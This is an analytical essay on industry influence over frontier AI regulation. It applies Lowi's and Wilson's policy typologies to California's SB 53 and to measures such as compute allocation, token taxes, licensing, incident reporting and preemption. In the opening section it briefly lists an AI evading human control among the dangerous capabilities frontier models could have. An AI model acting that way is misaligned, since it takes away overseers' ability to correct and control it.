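# How industry influence varies across types of frontier AI regulation

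## What measures have been proposed for frontier AI, and what counts as industry influence over them?

Frontier AI regulation consists of enacted and proposed laws that apply to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, legislators and researchers have suggested taxing these companies, requiring them to get permission before releasing a model, requiring them to report on their safety work, and steering computing power towards or away from them. The companies lobby over all these measures, and some have asked for rules that others oppose. They may have less influence over a tax than over a reporting requirement. Finding out requires some agreement on what the measures are and what counts as influence.

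### Frontier developers and the firms around them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The paper acknowledges that the definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

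Legislators have therefore relied on measurable thresholds, such as training compute and revenue. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model but had little revenue would have only the lighter duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

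Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also unclear whether failed training runs count toward a compute threshold, or whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data does. They would rather select companies for regulation, for instance by annual spending on AI research, and they estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. The choice of threshold matters for industry influence because a company can escape a duty by getting the threshold moved, even if the duty itself doesn't change.

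Many other firms have a stake in frontier AI regulation. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the processors, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent them out. Investors own shares in developers and sometimes in their competitors. Start-ups build products on frontier models or hope to train their own. These firms' interests can conflict. If a government bans the sale of advanced chips abroad, a chip maker loses customers, but domestic developers may find chips easier to buy and face weaker foreign rivals. Google trains models, designs chips and rents out computing power, so a single rule can help one part of the company and hurt another.

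Trade groups represent mixed memberships, so their position on a bill may differ from an individual developer's. Industry was split over California's SB 53, for example. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), listed Anthropic among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended.

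### The measures and what they would cost or give

A levy is a compulsory payment. Government can charge it on a developer's revenue or profit, on an input such as chips, or on each use of the product, and can collect it in shares instead of cash. A 2 per cent levy on revenue would take $10 million a year from a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, without restricting what the company could train. A young firm with no profits would pay a charge on computing power but not one on profits. Payment in shares requires no cash but dilutes the existing owners' stakes.

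Compute allocation is a public decision about who gets processing power, whether by grant, subsidy, priority rule or export restriction. As a small example, SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for research, though that part of the act takes effect only once the legislature funds it. Allocation can benefit a developer, for instance by subsidising a data centre, or make the developer wait longer for compute if the state gives priority to universities or hospitals.

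Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a government body agrees. The developer would apply and submit test results, and the regulator could refuse or attach conditions. Anderljung and colleagues included licensing among their options in a 2023 paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although authorship did not commit their employers. Developers would face delays and the risk of refusal after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. An established developer might still see an advantage, since a slow and expensive procedure keeps out newcomers.

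Reporting rules require companies to disclose information but let them decide whether to release a model. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and include summaries of their risk assessments in a report on each new model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The direct expense is modest, and the maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large. The legal exposure may matter more, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. In return, it can see what its competitors disclose.

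An audit duty requires a company to have an outsider check what it says about itself. Illinois has gone furthest among the states. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers there must have a yearly independent audit from January 2028. The law also sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the report. California and New York have no such duty. A developer would have to pay the auditor, open confidential systems to outsiders and risk a published finding against it, but a clean audit is worth more to customers than a company's own assurance.

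Under liability rules, a developer whose carelessness causes harm must pay for it afterward. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that such duties may have partly restated existing law. A developer could owe nothing for years and then face ruinous damages. It keeps control over its own precautions but doesn't know beforehand whether a court will find them good enough.

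Preemption determines which government may regulate. A federal law can displace state laws, or it can set a floor and let stricter state laws survive. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would combine audits and incident reports with a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, another law firm's briefing. States can also preempt local rules, as SB 53 does with recent ones on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. Complying with one national standard costs developers less than complying with fifty state ones. If the federal rule is weak or there is none, developers can also use preemption to get rid of state rules they failed to stop.

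A single bill, SB 53, contains a reporting rule, a plan for compute allocation and a preemption clause. A developer can get what it wants on some of these and not others, so it makes more sense to assess influence clause by clause than for the bill as a whole. The measures also distribute costs, benefits and coercion very differently, and the political scientists Theodore Lowi and James Q. Wilson based their typologies of policy on such differences.

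### Influence as a difference

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) follows a common usage and treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what happens. By this definition, a company's influence over a measure is the difference between the policy the government adopted and the one it would have adopted without the company's actions, such as lobbying, funding campaigns, supplying expertise or threatening to leave.

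Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and a developer wants a 2. Legislators would have passed an 8, but after the developer lobbies them they pass a 6. The developer has moved the rule by two points, though the result is still four points from what it wanted. Now suppose the draft starts at 6 and campaigners would have pushed it to 9, but the developer's lobbying holds it at 6. The developer's influence is three points, even though the text doesn't change. Dür likewise argues that a group that counters other lobbying has been influential even if it only avoids a worse outcome.

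The definition must be broadened to include influence without lobbying. For example, a governor may drop a tax because she expects that a developer would otherwise build its next data centre elsewhere. Political scientists call this structural power, and Dür counts it as a channel of influence. The right comparison in this case is with a state that has no data centre to lose.

A company can influence a measure by blocking, weakening, redirecting or sponsoring it. It blocks a measure that would have become law without its opposition. It weakens a measure that still passes, for example by getting a penalty cut. It redirects a measure by shifting the burden without removing it, for example from the firm that trains a model to the firms that use it, or from a state regulator to a federal one. It sponsors a measure when its drafting, money or endorsement helps get the measure adopted, and the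 measure may be stricter than what would otherwise have passed. This definition of sponsoring is broader than California's formal one, under which three advocacy groups were sponsors of SB 53 and Anthropic was a supporter. Support counts as sponsoring here only if it made passage more likely or changed the content.

None of this implies wrongdoing. Bell and Hindmoor (2024) argue from Australian evidence, in *Business politics is usually about attempts to exert influence rather than power*, that much lobbying attributed to "business power" is better understood as an effort to negotiate agreements. Capture is a more serious charge. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the word only when industry intentionally acts to turn regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own. They say anyone alleging capture must offer a model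 of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) likewise tie capture to putting private welfare above public welfare in their interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

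Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture more broadly, as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, every successful letter to a legislator is capture, and the term no longer distinguishes good influence from bad. The narrower definition is more useful, but it requires somebody to say what the public interest is. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket taking it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency applying an old law, but it helps much less with frontier AI, where the argument is mostly over what the statute should contain.

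Showing that a company benefits from a rule proves even less than showing that it influenced the rule. Carpenter and Moss discuss the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to a workplace dust standard once they complied with it. He presumed that they valued the standard as a barrier to new competitors, but inertia or broad public support would explain its survival just as well. Similarly, a large AI developer may be comfortable with a reporting rule without valuing it as a barrier to competitors.

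Companies and governments often agree. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities to examine how far groups attain their goals with little or no lobbying. This may also have happened with SB 53, whose findings record that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer that welcomes a law requiring what it already does may have had no effect on that law, or it may have shaped the law years earlier by setting the practice that legislators copied.

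### A company that supports the bill and changes it

In a hypothetical case, a state bill would require a developer called Northgate to publish a safety plan, report accidents and pay for a yearly outside audit. In March, Northgate's chief executive endorses the bill in a newspaper. In April, its lobbyist sends the committee chair a copy with the audit clause struck out. The committee deletes the clause in May, the bill passes in June, and Northgate welcomes the new law.

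A tally of public positions would show Northgate as a company that backed a law and got it. But if the committee would otherwise have kept the clause, Northgate weakened the law by getting an audit duty removed. It may also have helped the law pass, if its endorsement won over two undecided members whose votes the bill needed. If the chair had already decided in February to drop the audit because the state had hardly any qualified auditors, Northgate had no influence over the clause, even though the endorsement, the lobbyist's draft and the final law would be exactly the same.

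Good evidence would therefore start with dated drafts, which show when the clause was removed, and the company's private requests, since public positions can mislead. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, warn that bargainers exaggerate their demands, but Northgate kept its real demand quiet. The researcher would also need records of meetings and the committee's own reasons for the change, and would then have to test rival explanations, such as a tight budget, public opinion, a threatened veto or another company's lobbying. Because much lobbying takes place in private, a gap in the record does not prove that no lobbying occurred.

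SB 53 offers a partial parallel. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that required third-party audits, but only from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee's September 2025 analysis listed the removal of this requirement among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a higher revenue threshold ($500 million, up from $100 million) and a lower maximum penalty ($1 million, down from $10 million). This is fairly strong evidence that opponents collectively weakened the bill. The analysis does not identify whose objection led to the removal of the audits, and it gives no grounds for attributing the change to Anthropic, which supported the bill. Settling that question would require the letters and marked-up drafts that the companies and the bill's author exchanged that summer.

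## Why might the kind of measure decide how much power industry has over it?

Tracing one clause, such as the audit requirement that California's legislature removed from SB 53, can show at best who changed that clause. It can't show whether the same companies would have done as well against a tax. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in the 1960s that the kind of policy a government proposes determines who fights over it, how they form alliances and which institution decides the outcome. If he was right, a developer that easily gets a reporting deadline extended could be nearly powerless against a tax, even with the same lobbyists and budget.

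### Lowi's claim that policies determine politics

Lowi first made the argument in 1964 in *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory*, a review essay about a study of American trade politics. Researchers had given conflicting accounts of how Congress set tariffs. E. E. Schattschneider wrote that the Hawley-Smoot tariff of 1930 accommodated anyone who wanted protection so readily that its opponents never organised. But well-organised groups fought openly over the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Kellow (2015) explains in *From Policy Typologies to Policy Feedback* that Lowi considered both accounts correct because the tariff had become a different type of policy. In 1930, Congress could grant one industry a duty without deciding how to treat others, but by 1962 one industry's treatment had consequences for the rest.

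Lowi argues that people's relationships depend on what they expect to get from one another, and that in politics, government policies determine those expectations. He concludes that each type of policy should produce its own type of political relationship. The claim that policies determine expectations is the most open to doubt, since two people can expect different things from the same bill.

The 1964 essay named three types of policy, and Hall and Nelson reproduce the definitions in *Institutional Structure and Time Horizon in a Simple Model*. With a distributive policy, government can split the benefits into small units and hand out each one without applying a general rule, so winners and losers need never confront each other. With a regulatory policy, government chooses directly whom to favour and whom to deprive, but must do so under a general rule, so one firm's case affects the next.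 A redistributive policy also sets groups against each other, but the groups are much broader, close to social classes.

Lowi illustrated the difference with an imaginary week in which the same members of the big business associations meet to discuss different policies. On Monday they discuss income tax and the welfare state, and they largely agree. On Tuesday they discuss regulation and split into trade groups with separate concerns. By Wednesday they are discussing subsidies, and even the trade groups have little common identity. For frontier AI, this would mean that a finding about "industry" from a fight over corporate tax is little help in predicting how the same companies will behave when a government offers to subsidise data centres.

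### The 1972 grid

Lowi (1972), in *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice*, made the types more systematic. He started from the premise that coercion is the most significant political fact about government, and he classified policies by how they coerce.

He first distinguished immediate coercion from remote coercion. A ban on fraudulent advertising is immediate, because the government can punish an advertiser who breaks it. Coercion is remote if the policy has no sanctions or only indirect ones. A subsidy is the usual example, since it coerces only the taxpayers who fund it.

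He then distinguished policies that act on individual conduct from those that act on what he called the environment of conduct. The advertising ban has no effect on a firm until somebody questions its advertisements. A change in the Federal Reserve's discount rate, by contrast, can affect whether a person invests even though no official knows the person exists.

Combining the two distinctions gives four types. The fourth, constituent policy, was not in the 1964 essay.

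| Type | Form of coercion | Lowi's examples | Actors | Alliances | Main arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Remote, on individual conduct | Land grants, subsidies, traditional tariffs | Single firms and local interests | Logrolling, in which each supports the others' benefits | Congressional committees |
| Regulatory | Immediate, on individual conduct | Bans on substandard goods and unfair competition | Trade associations | Bargaining in unstable coalitions | The floor of Congress |
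| Redistributive | Immediate, on the environment of conduct | Progressive income tax, social security, credit controls | Peak associations, which represent business or labour as a whole | Stable ideological camps | The executive, with an active Congress |
| Constituent | Remote, on the environment of conduct | New agencies, changes to electoral districts | Political parties | Party discipline | National party leadership |

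To test the scheme, Lowi took 17 published case studies of American lawmaking and recorded what each author had reported about the participants, their alliances and the institutions that mattered. In all four distributive cases, single actors traded favours, and the president had little power and had to ask for support. Trade associations dominated the six regulatory cases, and most of their coalitions were unstable. The seven redistributive cases had lasting ideological divisions, and the executive led the lawmaking in five of them. Lowi did not test constituent policy, so the table's last row is based on the logic of the grid and a few historical examples.

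Lowi compared different types of policy under one president, Franklin Roosevelt. In 1933, Congress quickly approved a series of redistributive measures on money and banking that Roosevelt sent it, but it substantially rewrote that year's Securities Act, a regulatory measure drafted by his advisers. Lowi concluded that no president has enough independent power to pass important regulation without giving up a lot to build a coalition, and that popularity and grand speeches don't help much. The comparison isn't perfect, because the redistributive measures came during a banking emergency.

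Lowi also counted amendments to 62 bills. Members of Congress offered an average of 5.8 amendments to each distributive bill, 9.1 to each redistributive bill and 12.8 to each regulatory bill. In 67 per cent of the regulatory bills, the House made at least two significant changes over the sponsor's objections, compared with 24 per cent of the redistributive bills and none of the distributive ones. These are large differences, but there were only 15 regulatory bills, and Lowi reports no independent check on how he sorted the bills into types. He mentions 18 further case studies that showed about the same pattern, with "a few surprise exceptions" that he had yet to explain.

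Lowi studied the balance of power between committees, Congress and the president. He didn't measure how much companies got, so applying his work to industry influence requires a further inference. A company that wants a distributive benefit rarely faces organised opposition and may be able to sponsor the measure. On a regulatory bill, it faces rivals and other groups, but frequent rewriting gives it many chances to weaken or redirect the text. Redistributive bills tend to unite business, but a united business lobby can still lose, as when Roosevelt used mass support to overwhelm the opposition to his redistributive programmes.

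### Wilson's grid of costs and benefits

James Q. Wilson's alternative, developed in his 1973 book *Political Organizations*, starts from the incentive to organise. Suppose a safety rule costs each of ten developers $20 million a year and is worth $2 a year to each of 200 million people. The public gains $400 million a year, twice what the developers lose. Yet each developer has a good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to support the rule for $2.

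The economist Mancur Olson explained why greater numbers don't make up for this. Everyone in a large group can enjoy what the group wins without contributing, so many people contribute nothing. Greenberg, Miller and colleagues (1977) draw attention to Olson's exceptions in *Developing Public Policy Theory*. A large group can organise if some members gain disproportionately, or if it can coerce its members or offer them separate rewards. A charity with full-time AI safety staff can also reduce the problem, because its donors have already paid for people to take part.

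Wilson calls the four combinations client, entrepreneurial, interest-group and majoritarian politics. In client politics, a few actors gain and the cost is spread over many, as with a subsidy to one industry. The beneficiaries organise, those who pay barely notice, and industry usually gets its way. In entrepreneurial politics, a few firms bear the cost of a measure that benefits the public, and they can normally block it unless a politician, campaigner or journalist mobilises people who would otherwise not get involved.

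In interest-group politics, both costs and benefits are concentrated, so organised groups fight one another and no single industry controls the result. In majoritarian politics, both are spread widely, so no small group has a special reason to take over the issue, and parties and public opinion matter most.

The largest disagreement with Lowi concerns regulation. Lowi has one regulatory type, and he expects trade associations to bargain over it in shifting coalitions. Wilson divides regulation by who benefits. Kellow argues that Lowi's scheme leaves out an important type, regulation that restrains a narrow interest for the benefit of the public. Most proposed safety rules for frontier AI appear to be of this type. If a bill required developers to protect their models from theft, Lowi would expect alliances to shift as the bill changed. Wilson would expect the developers to stay on one side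 throughout, with a poorly organised public on the other.

Lowi and Wilson also differ on taxes. A tax on a handful of AI companies acts immediately and through prices, so it falls in Lowi's redistributive category, along with the income tax. He would expect business in general to unite against it. Wilson's reasoning suggests that other businesses would have little reason to get involved, because only a handful of companies pay. The better theory here would be the one that correctly predicts whether a company that uses AI but doesn't build it, such as a supermarket chain, opposes the tax.

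Researchers have tried to combine the schemes, but the types don't correspond neatly. Kellow treats redistribution as a policy with widespread costs and benefits, while Hall and Nelson treat both as concentrated. Both readings make sense, because a tax on high incomes may fall on millions of people who are also an identifiable class with something to defend. The term "concentrated cost" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether few people bear the cost or each of them bears a lot.

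Hall and Nelson add a third distinction, between policies that officials administer under a general rule and those they administer case by case, which makes eight arenas instead of four. Where costs and benefits are both concentrated, they expect a general rule to produce open conflict between organised groups. In the same situation, they expect case-by-case decisions to divide an existing group between members who hope to be accommodated and members who expect to lose. This could matter a good deal for AI licences, because a regulator who judges each application separately gives each developer a reason to seek the regulator's favour and less reason to support its competitors.

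### Can anyone classify a real policy?

Greenberg and colleagues tried to test Lowi's hypotheses, among others, on dozens of case studies, and had trouble assigning cases to types. In one case, the Chicago Transit Authority asked Illinois for a subsidy, which looked like an ordinary distributive measure. The proposal failed largely because of a dispute over whose money would pay for it, which was a regulatory or redistributive matter. Greenberg and colleagues also quote Wilson's observation that an urban renewal programme regulates land use, redistributes housing and distributes benefits to contractors.

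Other readers had the same experience. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* describes the scheme as attractive, but its writer "could never really decide where to draw the lines" and noticed that the agencies of most interest always seemed to administer several types of policy.

Lowi partly anticipated this by advising readers to substitute "statute" for "policy", which gives them a definite text to classify. But a statute can contain several types, as SB 53 does. It works better to classify each clause separately, or to consider a policy's benefits separately from its costs, as Greenberg and colleagues suggest. The Chicago subsidy would then have a distributive benefit and a disputed charge. However, classifying clauses separately can hide the trades that legislators make between them. For example, a developer may accept a reporting duty because the same bill contains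 preemption, and someone who analyses only the reporting clause would miss this.

A second objection is that a policy's type depends on what people think it does. Steinberger (1980), in *Typologies of Public Policy*, treated the construction of meaning as central to the policy process. For example, Greenberg and colleagues would initially have classified Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, as redistributive, because it taxed workers to pay for the benefits. The American Medical Association tried to present it as government regulation of doctors, and persuaded some people but not others. Lowi's theory does not specify whose view should determine the type.

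Kellow replies that people's ability to change a policy's type is not a defect in the theory. A politician who frames a measure as distributive can narrow the conflict over it, and Lowi himself regarded redistributive framing as a way to bring in more supporters or opponents. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that policies determine politics, because in these cases politics determines the policy type. Campaigners may call a licence for AI models a safety measure, while a start-up calls it a barrier to entry. If the start-up's description prevails and alliances then change, its framing was a form of influence, and the text of the bill alone can't explain the result.

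The third objection is circularity. Suppose an analyst calls one bill regulatory because AI developers disagree over it, and another redistributive because they unite against it. The theory would then fit any case, because the analyst used the industry's response to choose the category. Greenberg and colleagues make a related point about timing. Participants' perceptions, and sometimes the policy type itself, may settle only after the struggle has begun, so an apparent prediction may be a description made after the event.

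Lowi came to share some of this concern. According to Kellow, he eventually dropped the likelihood of coercion from the grid because it "lacked jurisprudential value and encouraged circular reasoning". A plausible explanation is that the likelihood of punishment depends on enforcement, which depends on politics. Lowi replaced the likelihood of coercion with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules that impose duties and rules that confer powers. A reader can usually tell from a statute whether it imposes a duty, without knowing who lobbied for it. A measure still has to be classified before looking at the politics, but this distinction makes that easier.

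Kellow thinks constituent policy should not be a type. An agency, once set up, can distribute, regulate or redistribute, so in his view listing its creation beside those functions confuses two levels of abstraction. He also notes that distributive and redistributive policies are in opposite corners of Lowi's grid, although both place their costs on a broad population. His revised grid classifies policies by whether their duties and benefits are public or private. That brings it close to Wilson's, even though Lowi always opposed economic interpretations of his work.

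A further difficulty, raised by the political scientist Paul Pierson, whose work Kellow reviews, is that regulatory policy seems to produce different politics in different historical periods. Pierson also argued that a policy's effects depend on institutions and party systems. Policies also change the groups that later fight over them. In the early 1970s, American regulators began to impose rules that covered many industries at once instead of a single industry. According to David Vogel's history, which Kellow quotes, this made executives more aware of their common interests and helped to revive organisations such as the US Chamber of Commerce. A duty on five frontier developers might similarly have quite different politics from the same duty on every company that uses AI.

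Moral conviction may also make the predictions wrong. Lowi's collected essays, *Arenas of Power*, extend the scheme to "social regulatory policy", in which radicals pursue moral goals. A campaigner who believes advanced AI could kill everyone may refuse to accept a lower penalty in return for an earlier start date, and the bargaining Lowi expected over regulation would then break down. Kellow prefers not to add types for moral issues. He cites Bruce Yandle's finding that moral campaigners and self-interested groups often form coalitions behind successful regulation, so industry may be on the same side as the moral campaigners.

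Greenberg and colleagues say that the theory can be improved. They recommend fixing the point at which a policy counts as made, stating whose perceptions matter and specifying the conditions under which a hypothesis should hold. It is therefore unfair of Hall and Nelson to cite them as an example of "nihilistic assertions that reality is simply too complex" for useful generalisation. Under Greenberg and colleagues' restrictions, typologies are still useful for making predictions that researchers can check, but not for explaining results after the fact.

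### Six measures and what to expect from them

The classifications below follow four rules meant to answer these objections. Each classification applies to a clause, not a whole bill. It uses the text as introduced, before lobbying has changed it. It treats the source of the money separately from its destination. A cost or benefit counts as concentrated if it falls mainly on a few dozen organisations or fewer and is large enough for them to notice. This last rule is a judgement, and a different cut-off would change how some measures are classified.

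| Measure | Lowi's type | Wilson's type | Prediction that could turn out false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute cluster | Distributive | Client | Suppliers and universities support it, and frontier developers don't campaign against it |
| Priority for domestic chip buyers | Regulatory | Interest-group | Chip makers and large domestic buyers take opposite sides |
| Token tax | Redistributive | Entrepreneurial | Lowi: business in general joins the opposition. Wilson: developers oppose it largely alone |
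| Licence | Regulatory | Entrepreneurial, or interest-group if it protects established firms | All established developers oppose a licence covering their current models, and at least one supports a version that exempts them |
| Incident-reporting duty | Regulatory | Entrepreneurial, with low costs | Developers get the terms changed but don't defeat the duty |
| Preemption | Constituent | Client, or interest-group if state officials organise | Lowi: legislators vote with their parties. Wilson, if client: developers win against little organised opposition |

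A public compute cluster is distributive because it coerces nobody except the taxpayers who fund it, and its managers can divide computing time among individual users. The benefits go to the researchers who use it and the companies that sell the chips, while the cost to each taxpayer is tiny. Frontier developers should have little reason to oppose a cluster much smaller than their own. This prediction would fail if they campaigned against it, perhaps because it was large enough to help new competitors.

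Small changes in design could alter the politics. If the legislature funded the cluster with a fee on developers, developers would have a concentrated cost to fight, and the proposal might end as the Chicago subsidy did. Lowi also noted that even a vague rule, such as a mild anti-discrimination provision in an education subsidy, begins to turn a distributive policy into a regulatory one. A requirement that users of the cluster pass a safety test could do the same, because it would give organised groups a common standard to argue about.

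A rule that chip makers must fill domestic orders before foreign ones also allocates compute, but it isn't distributive, because it imposes a duty on sellers that government could punish them for breaking. The costs fall on a few chip makers, which might lose foreign sales, and the benefits go to cloud companies and developers that want chips sooner. Under both Wilson's scheme and Lowi's, this should produce organised conflict within the technology industry, and a trade association with both groups as members would probably avoid taking a position. The prediction would be wrong if buyers and sellers took the same side, which could happen if buyers feared offending the company they depended on for chips, or if chips were so plentiful that priority was worth nothing.

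Government could give domestic buyers a similar advantage by paying part of their chip bills, a distributive subsidy that chip makers would have strong reason to support. If an official instead approved each export order individually, the process would be closer to Hall and Nelson's case-by-case arena. Each chip maker might then put more effort into getting its own orders approved than into repealing the rule.

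A token tax is a charge on the text or other data that a model processes, which developers measure in small units called tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, a developer whose models processed 100 trillion tokens a year would owe $50 million. Shared equally among 250 million adults, that would be 20 cents each. On Wilson's account, this is a clear case of entrepreneurial politics, and developers should be able to stop the tax unless somebody mobilises the public. On Lowi's grid it is redistributive, because it acts immediately but through prices, and no official has to judge anyone's conduct. It fits his 1964 definition less well, because that definition refers to social classes and the tax would fall on a handful of companies.

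Lowi's account predicts that associations with few AI companies among their members will campaign hard against the token tax, while Wilson's predicts that they will stay out. Lowi also observed from his cases that a redistributive bill will probably fail when the executive is inactive, so a token tax that passed without a president's or governor's active support would be evidence against his account.

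Who receives the tax revenue could matter as much as the tax rate. If the money went into a fund for workers who lost their jobs to AI, unions would have a concentrated benefit to defend, and the politics would move towards Wilson's interest-group type. If the tax appeared as a separate charge on every customer's bill and the revenue went to the general budget, the costs and benefits would both be diffuse, and the measure would be majoritarian.

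A licence is the clearest example of Lowi's regulatory type, because it lets government forbid a particular company to release a particular model. Creating the licensing agency would be constituent policy, but the company cares about the prohibition. The costs fall on a few developers while the safety benefits are spread across the public, so Wilson's entrepreneurial type fits best at first. George Stigler's theory that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit suggests an exception, because a licence can give established developers an advantage over newcomers.

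An exemption for models already on the market would make this advantage much larger, because established developers could keep selling their products while a newcomer waited for permission to sell its first. The prediction therefore compares a licence that has this exemption with the same licence without it. It would fail if established developers opposed both versions equally, or if one of them supported the version without the exemption. Such support would suggest that the developer valued something else, such as public trust or safety itself.

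Greenberg and colleagues describe a dispute over a proposal to abolish milk price controls in Florida, which shows why established firms and newcomers need separate treatment. The three largest dairies would have lost profits at first but could have expected a larger market share later, whereas independent distributors risked going out of business. A single measure of what "the industry" had at stake would have been a meaningless average. An AI licence could similarly inconvenience one developer and put another out of business.

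How much discretion the legislature gives the licensing agency also affects the politics. Lowi warned that when an agency has very broad regulatory authority, the politics can become stable and private over time. If a statute told officials to license "safe" models and left the rest to them, a public fight might give way to quiet negotiation between the agency and a few applicants.

An incident-reporting duty is also regulatory, since a company that hides an incident can face a penalty. It differs from a licence mainly in being less of a burden, because a developer can release its model on schedule and may never have an incident to report. With less at stake, the developer has less reason to spend heavily on defeating the bill and more reason to bargain over definitions, deadlines and penalties. The frequent amendments in Lowi's regulatory cases also suggest this. SB 53 fits the pattern,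 but its history was already known when these predictions were made, so they have to be tested on later bills in other states. The prediction fails if developers defeat such duties outright, or if legislatures pass them without concessions.

A reporting duty can become almost a licence if the company must stop using a model after an incident until an official allows it to resume. Developers would probably fight that version much harder. Extending the duty to every business that uses AI would raise the total cost but spread it widely. Vogel's history suggests that general business associations would then get involved, and a bill that had divided AI developers might unite businesses in the rest of the economy against it.

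Preemption is the hardest of the six to classify. It moves authority from one government to another, which makes it constituent policy in Lowi's terms, so he would expect party leaders to dominate. In Wilson's terms, a federal law that cancelled state AI rules and put nothing in their place would be close to client politics, because a few developers would save money while residents of many states would each lose a little protection. But governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who are well organised, would lose authority. If they resist in large numbers, the measure belongs under interest-group politics, and developers face opponents with staff, lawyers and access to Congress.

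If Lowi is right, legislators would split over preemption along party lines, so joint opposition from Republican and Democratic state officials would count against his view. Kellow's criticism of constituent policy suggests instead that preemption has no politics of its own, only those of the rules it would remove or introduce. A developer would then support preempting a strict state licence but have little interest in preempting a reporting duty it already meets. Developers would also support floor preemption less than full preemption, because floor preemption leaves stricter state laws in place. If developers spent as much on displacing weak rules as on displacing strict ones, they would probably want uniformity itself, and Lowi would have been right to treat the choice of which government regulates as a separate type of policy.

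## How do AI developers influence policy, and how can that influence be measured?

Lowi and Wilson predict who will fight over a measure, but they say less about how a company gets what it wants from officials. AI developers do this by shaping the agenda, lobbying, supplying technical information, funding research and advocacy, hiring people from government and giving money to campaigns. They also benefit from governments' dependence on their investment and technology, even if they never ask for anything. Officials usually get something useful in return, and what they need varies with the measure. A regulator writing a safety test needs data that only developers have, whereas a tax office can collect a levy on revenue without such data.

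Wei and colleagues asked experts which channels of industry influence matter most in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people from American government, research and advocacy organisations, and did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert saw a table of possible channels, could add others, and said which were most relevant at the time.

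### Setting the agenda

Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other channel of influence. The company describes the problem and often offers a ready-made solution. A legislator with a small staff gets a policy the staff did not have to develop, and some assurance that companies can accept it.

The interviewees said that companies tell policymakers regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. They said companies also ask for rules on particular uses of AI, which would fall on the firms that deploy models, instead of rules on the models themselves. Companies also publish their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, and some experts worried that these become the starting point for legislation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful, since self-regulation can be beneficial.

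Agenda-setting should matter most for licences and levies, because legislators have to believe a problem is serious before they propose anything so burdensome. If most members of Congress see AI mainly as a contest with China, they will see a licence as a handicap and nobody will draft one. With reporting rules, a company is more likely to use agenda-setting to shape the rule than to prevent it, and it does this by giving legislators a voluntary practice to copy. A researcher can then compare the resulting law with the company's policy, but has no text to compare if a licence was never drafted.

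In seven interviews, experts said that the status of technology executives and engineers makes officials more receptive to their views. One expert said that some politicians simply want to be near "the cool tech CEO". In another seven, experts said that companies exert influence through the media, for example by paying for sponsored articles or hosting events with news outlets, although two experts said some outlets are very hostile to technology companies.

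### Lobbying and technical information

Direct advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and briefings, came up as a channel of influence in thirteen interviews. Lobbyists object to particular clauses, suggest replacement wording and tell legislators what other companies would accept. This gives legislators early warning of opposition and perhaps a bill that can pass. One expert thought the impression of an industry consensus was the biggest channel, because governments often defer to it. This makes trade associations valuable to their larger members, who may have more say over the association's position.

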